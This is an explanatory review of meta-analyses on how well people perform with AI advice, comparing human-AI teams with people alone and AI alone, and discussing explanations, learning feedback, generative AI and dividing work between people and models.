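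Results vary between settings. Schemmer and colleagues give a prediction interval of −0.59 to 0.74 for adding explanations to advice, so a new experiment could find substantial harm or benefit. The largest benefit in their analysis came from a diabetes task with only 15 people in the group that saw explanations. The experiment on the fat content of meals also favoured explanations, but when they compared average scores per person, the confidence interval for the gain ran from −0.01 to 1.02, which just includes no effect.

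### Two standards for people with AI

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision.

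Vaccaro and colleagues compared people who had AI help with people working alone, and also with whichever did better on average in that experiment, people alone or the AI alone. Beating the better of the two is complementary performance, which they call "synergy".

| Effects included | Number | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | 0.64 | −0.23 |
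| AI better alone | 249 | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| People better alone | 121 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Explanation shown | 142 | 0.62 | −0.25 |
| No explanation | 228 | 0.65 | −0.21 |
| Confidence score shown | 101 | 0.59 | −0.12 |
| No confidence score | 269 | 0.66 | −0.29 |

Whether the person or the AI performed better alone made the largest difference. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference by either standard. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should focus less on these features and more on the relative skill of people and AI, the type of task and how the work is divided.

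The average effect differed significantly by type of task. It was −0.27 when people chose among options or gave a number, and 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. Only 34 effects came from creative tasks, too few to establish a gain over the better of the person or the model working alone.

These comparisons between groups of experiments are weaker evidence than random assignment within a single experiment, because researchers who show explanations may also choose different tasks or models. For explanations, however, Haag's analysis of direct comparisons supports the same conclusion.

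### Why advice can help while people make it worse

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong that shows how the two standards relate. It used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate. The table lists two of these tasks beside the apartment and hotel review studies.

| Task | People alone | People with help | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
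| Apartment prices, first experiment (average error) | $331,000 | About $237,000 | About $165,000 |
| Hotel reviews, 2019, label and stated accuracy | 51.1% | 74.6% | 87% |
| Hotel reviews, 2020, all forms of help | 60.4% | 74.0% | 86.3% |
| Hotel reviews, Cabrera and colleagues | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Bird photographs, Cabrera and colleagues | 81% | 90% | 73% |

In the first four rows, AI help closed between about half and four-fifths of the gap between people's own performance and the AI's. People with help did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, because they moved only part of the way towards a better adviser. The results therefore show that AI advice helps when the comparison is with people alone, and that people spoil good advice when it is with the AI.

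The useful baseline for a person working with a model depends on what could replace that arrangement. If the law requires a judge to make the decision, the alternative is a judge without a risk score. A website that removes fake reviews could use the classifier alone, so on these figures, having people check every label would be worthwhile only if it raised accuracy above the classifier's 87%. Vaccaro and colleagues add that average accuracy can be misleading when a few errors are very serious. Including people may then be worthwhile if they prevent those errors, even if they make more mistakes overall.

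In the bird task, people were more accurate than the AI to begin with, and its advice still raised their accuracy by nine percentage points. They must have chosen selectively when to follow it, because switching to a weaker AI's answers at random would have lowered their accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answers. This would explain why the average was positive for the 121 effects where people working alone outperformed the AI. In the fake review task, people had little basis for judging when to trust their own answers.

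### What could distort the averages

Selective publication could make advice look more helpful than it is. If researchers and journals favour positive results, small experiments will be published mainly when they find large gains. In Vaccaro and colleagues' comparison with people alone, less precise results did show larger gains (p = 0.002), so their estimate of 0.64 may be too high. Their comparison with the better of the person or the model alone showed no such pattern (p = 0.44), and a preference for positive results would not easily explain its negative average. Haag found no sign of selective publication in either comparison.

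The choice of tasks is a greater concern. In two-thirds of Vaccaro and colleagues' effects, the AI alone did better than the human alone. Those effects averaged −0.54 and the rest averaged 0.46, so an even split would have brought the overall average close to zero. The overall figure of −0.23 therefore partly reflects which tasks researchers chose to study, and it does not predict what will happen in a particular workplace. Among the 315 effects that measured accuracy in decision tasks, 44% were positive.

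A few papers can also dominate a small meta-analysis. Schemmer and colleagues pooled 33 comparisons of explained advice with no advice, of which 14 came from Bansal and colleagues and nine from Liu and colleagues. This makes it hard to interpret their finding that explained advice had an average effect of 0.72 on tasks with text and 0.01 on tasks with tables of attributes. Six of the eight comparisons with tables came from Liu and colleagues' two tasks about defendants, in which the model was less than eight percentage points better than people, so there was little to gain from following its advice, whatever the format of the data.

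Most experiments also gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. When people saw explanations without this feedback, they did worse with the AI than the better of the person or the AI alone (an average effect of −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the average was 0.30, but it came from only 24 effects, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48.

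None of the 74 papers varied feedback at random, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do. The existing direct tests are less encouraging. In one, Ahn and colleagues told a randomly chosen group the outcome of each speed date, and that group's accuracy improved only slightly.

### Newer models and advice from language models

Most of the models in the earlier experiments were simple classifiers or neural networks built for one task. The 2024 results gave some reason to think that newer systems might work better with people. People using simple models did much worse than the better of the person or the model alone (−0.59), while people using deep neural networks did about as well (−0.02). The average effect also rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from 2023.

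Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, tested whether the pattern holds for generative AI, such as language models and image generators. They excluded simple predictive models and used AI agents to find papers and extract the numbers. By late October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 effects from 420 peer-reviewed papers.

| Comparison | 2024 meta-analysis | *AutoAnalysis*, generative AI only |
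|---|---|---|
| With people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| With the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The intervals overlap, so the newer estimates do not clearly differ from the older ones, and outdated models alone cannot explain why people with AI do worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. The second comparison is much less certain than the first because it rests on 54 experiments instead of 451. Without the most unusual experiments, the shortfall was −0.20. Small experiments again showed larger gains over people alone.

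The agents may also have made mistakes. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and an auditing agent built on a different company's model did the same. It agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in its sample of extracted data. The researchers say their own checks were too small to establish how reliable the process is.

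Two results from *AutoAnalysis* differ from the 2024 findings. Crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, so the size of the benefit in crowdworker experiments may not carry over to other people. Gains over people alone were also larger when the AI explained its output (p = 0.002), but this result comes from comparing different experiments. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and they tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests.

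A direct comparison provides less support for explanations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model led people to follow an AI's predictions more often but did not improve their accuracy on average. The increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones.

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 21 comparisons of creative work, with 2,798 participants. People with generative AI produced ideas that were somewhat more creative than those of people without it (0.27, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.53). These comparisons do not show whether the AI would have done as well by itself.

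If people keep moving only part of the way towards the AI's answers, a more accurate AI will improve their decisions but widen the gap between their accuracy and the AI's. Dividing the work may be more promising than giving advice on every case. In one image task that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, a model classified the images on which it estimated it would do better than a person, and people classified the rest. Together they were right on 84% of images, compared with 75% for the model alone and 67% for people alone. The 2024 meta-analysis contained only three experiments that divided the work in advance, too few for a firm conclusion. In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments with some division of work had better results by both standards, although they may also have differed in other ways.
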